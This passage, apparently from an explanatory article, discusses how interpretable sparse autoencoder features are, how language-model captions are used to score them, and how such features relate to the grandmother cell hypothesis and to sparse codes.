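The type of autoencoder with the fewest active features scored best, but the type with the most came second, so sparseness alone does not make features interpretable. Accurate reconstruction is not enough either, since every autoencoder accounted for at least 89 per cent of the variation in the activations. This score did not correlate with another measure meant to capture interpretability, which is based on how similar a feature's top images are.

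The low scores may be partly due to the method. Captions leave out visual details, and the language model can make errors even when a feature is clear. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions in one test, the score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the captions did contain relevant information. They also gave people the same task for two features, which most participants recognised as "branches" and "water". The language model scored 0.66 and 0.88, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Two features are too few to show that the method works for thousands.

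### Does a one-concept feature revive the grandmother cell?

Suppose an autoencoder found a feature that was active only for one person's grandmother. The feature would be as selective as a grandmother cell, but the network might not contain a unit that responded only to her. The grandmother cell hypothesis is about single cells, whereas the autoencoder calculates its features from the activity of many units. Elhage and colleagues call such features "virtual neurons" to distinguish them from the network's own units.

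They also suggest defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit to. On this definition, a network with superposition behaves somewhat like a larger network with a local code. A grandmother unit could then exist in the imagined larger network but not in the real one.

The list of features depends partly on choices the analyst makes. In the three-feature example, A and B together give the activations (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with room for a fourth feature could learn that direction and describe the image with one active feature instead of two. If A and B often occur together, training for sparseness favours this description, even though the example defines A and B as separate features. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found the features of sparse autoencoders unstable or fragile, which is another reason not to treat any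 one list as the network's own set of features.

A direction can still affect what a network does. To test this, a researcher can change the activations along the direction and measure the effect on the output. In the three-feature example, adding B means lowering unit 1 by 0.5 and raising unit 2 by 0.87. If the output then changes as though B were present, the network uses the direction, even though neither unit represents B alone.

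Even when each feature has one clear meaning, the features form a sparse code rather than a local one. Colin and colleagues' autoencoders could use 38 features to describe a single patch, and each of those features also helps describe other patches. These features are closer to Barlow's cardinal cells, several of which contribute to each percept, than to grandmother cells.
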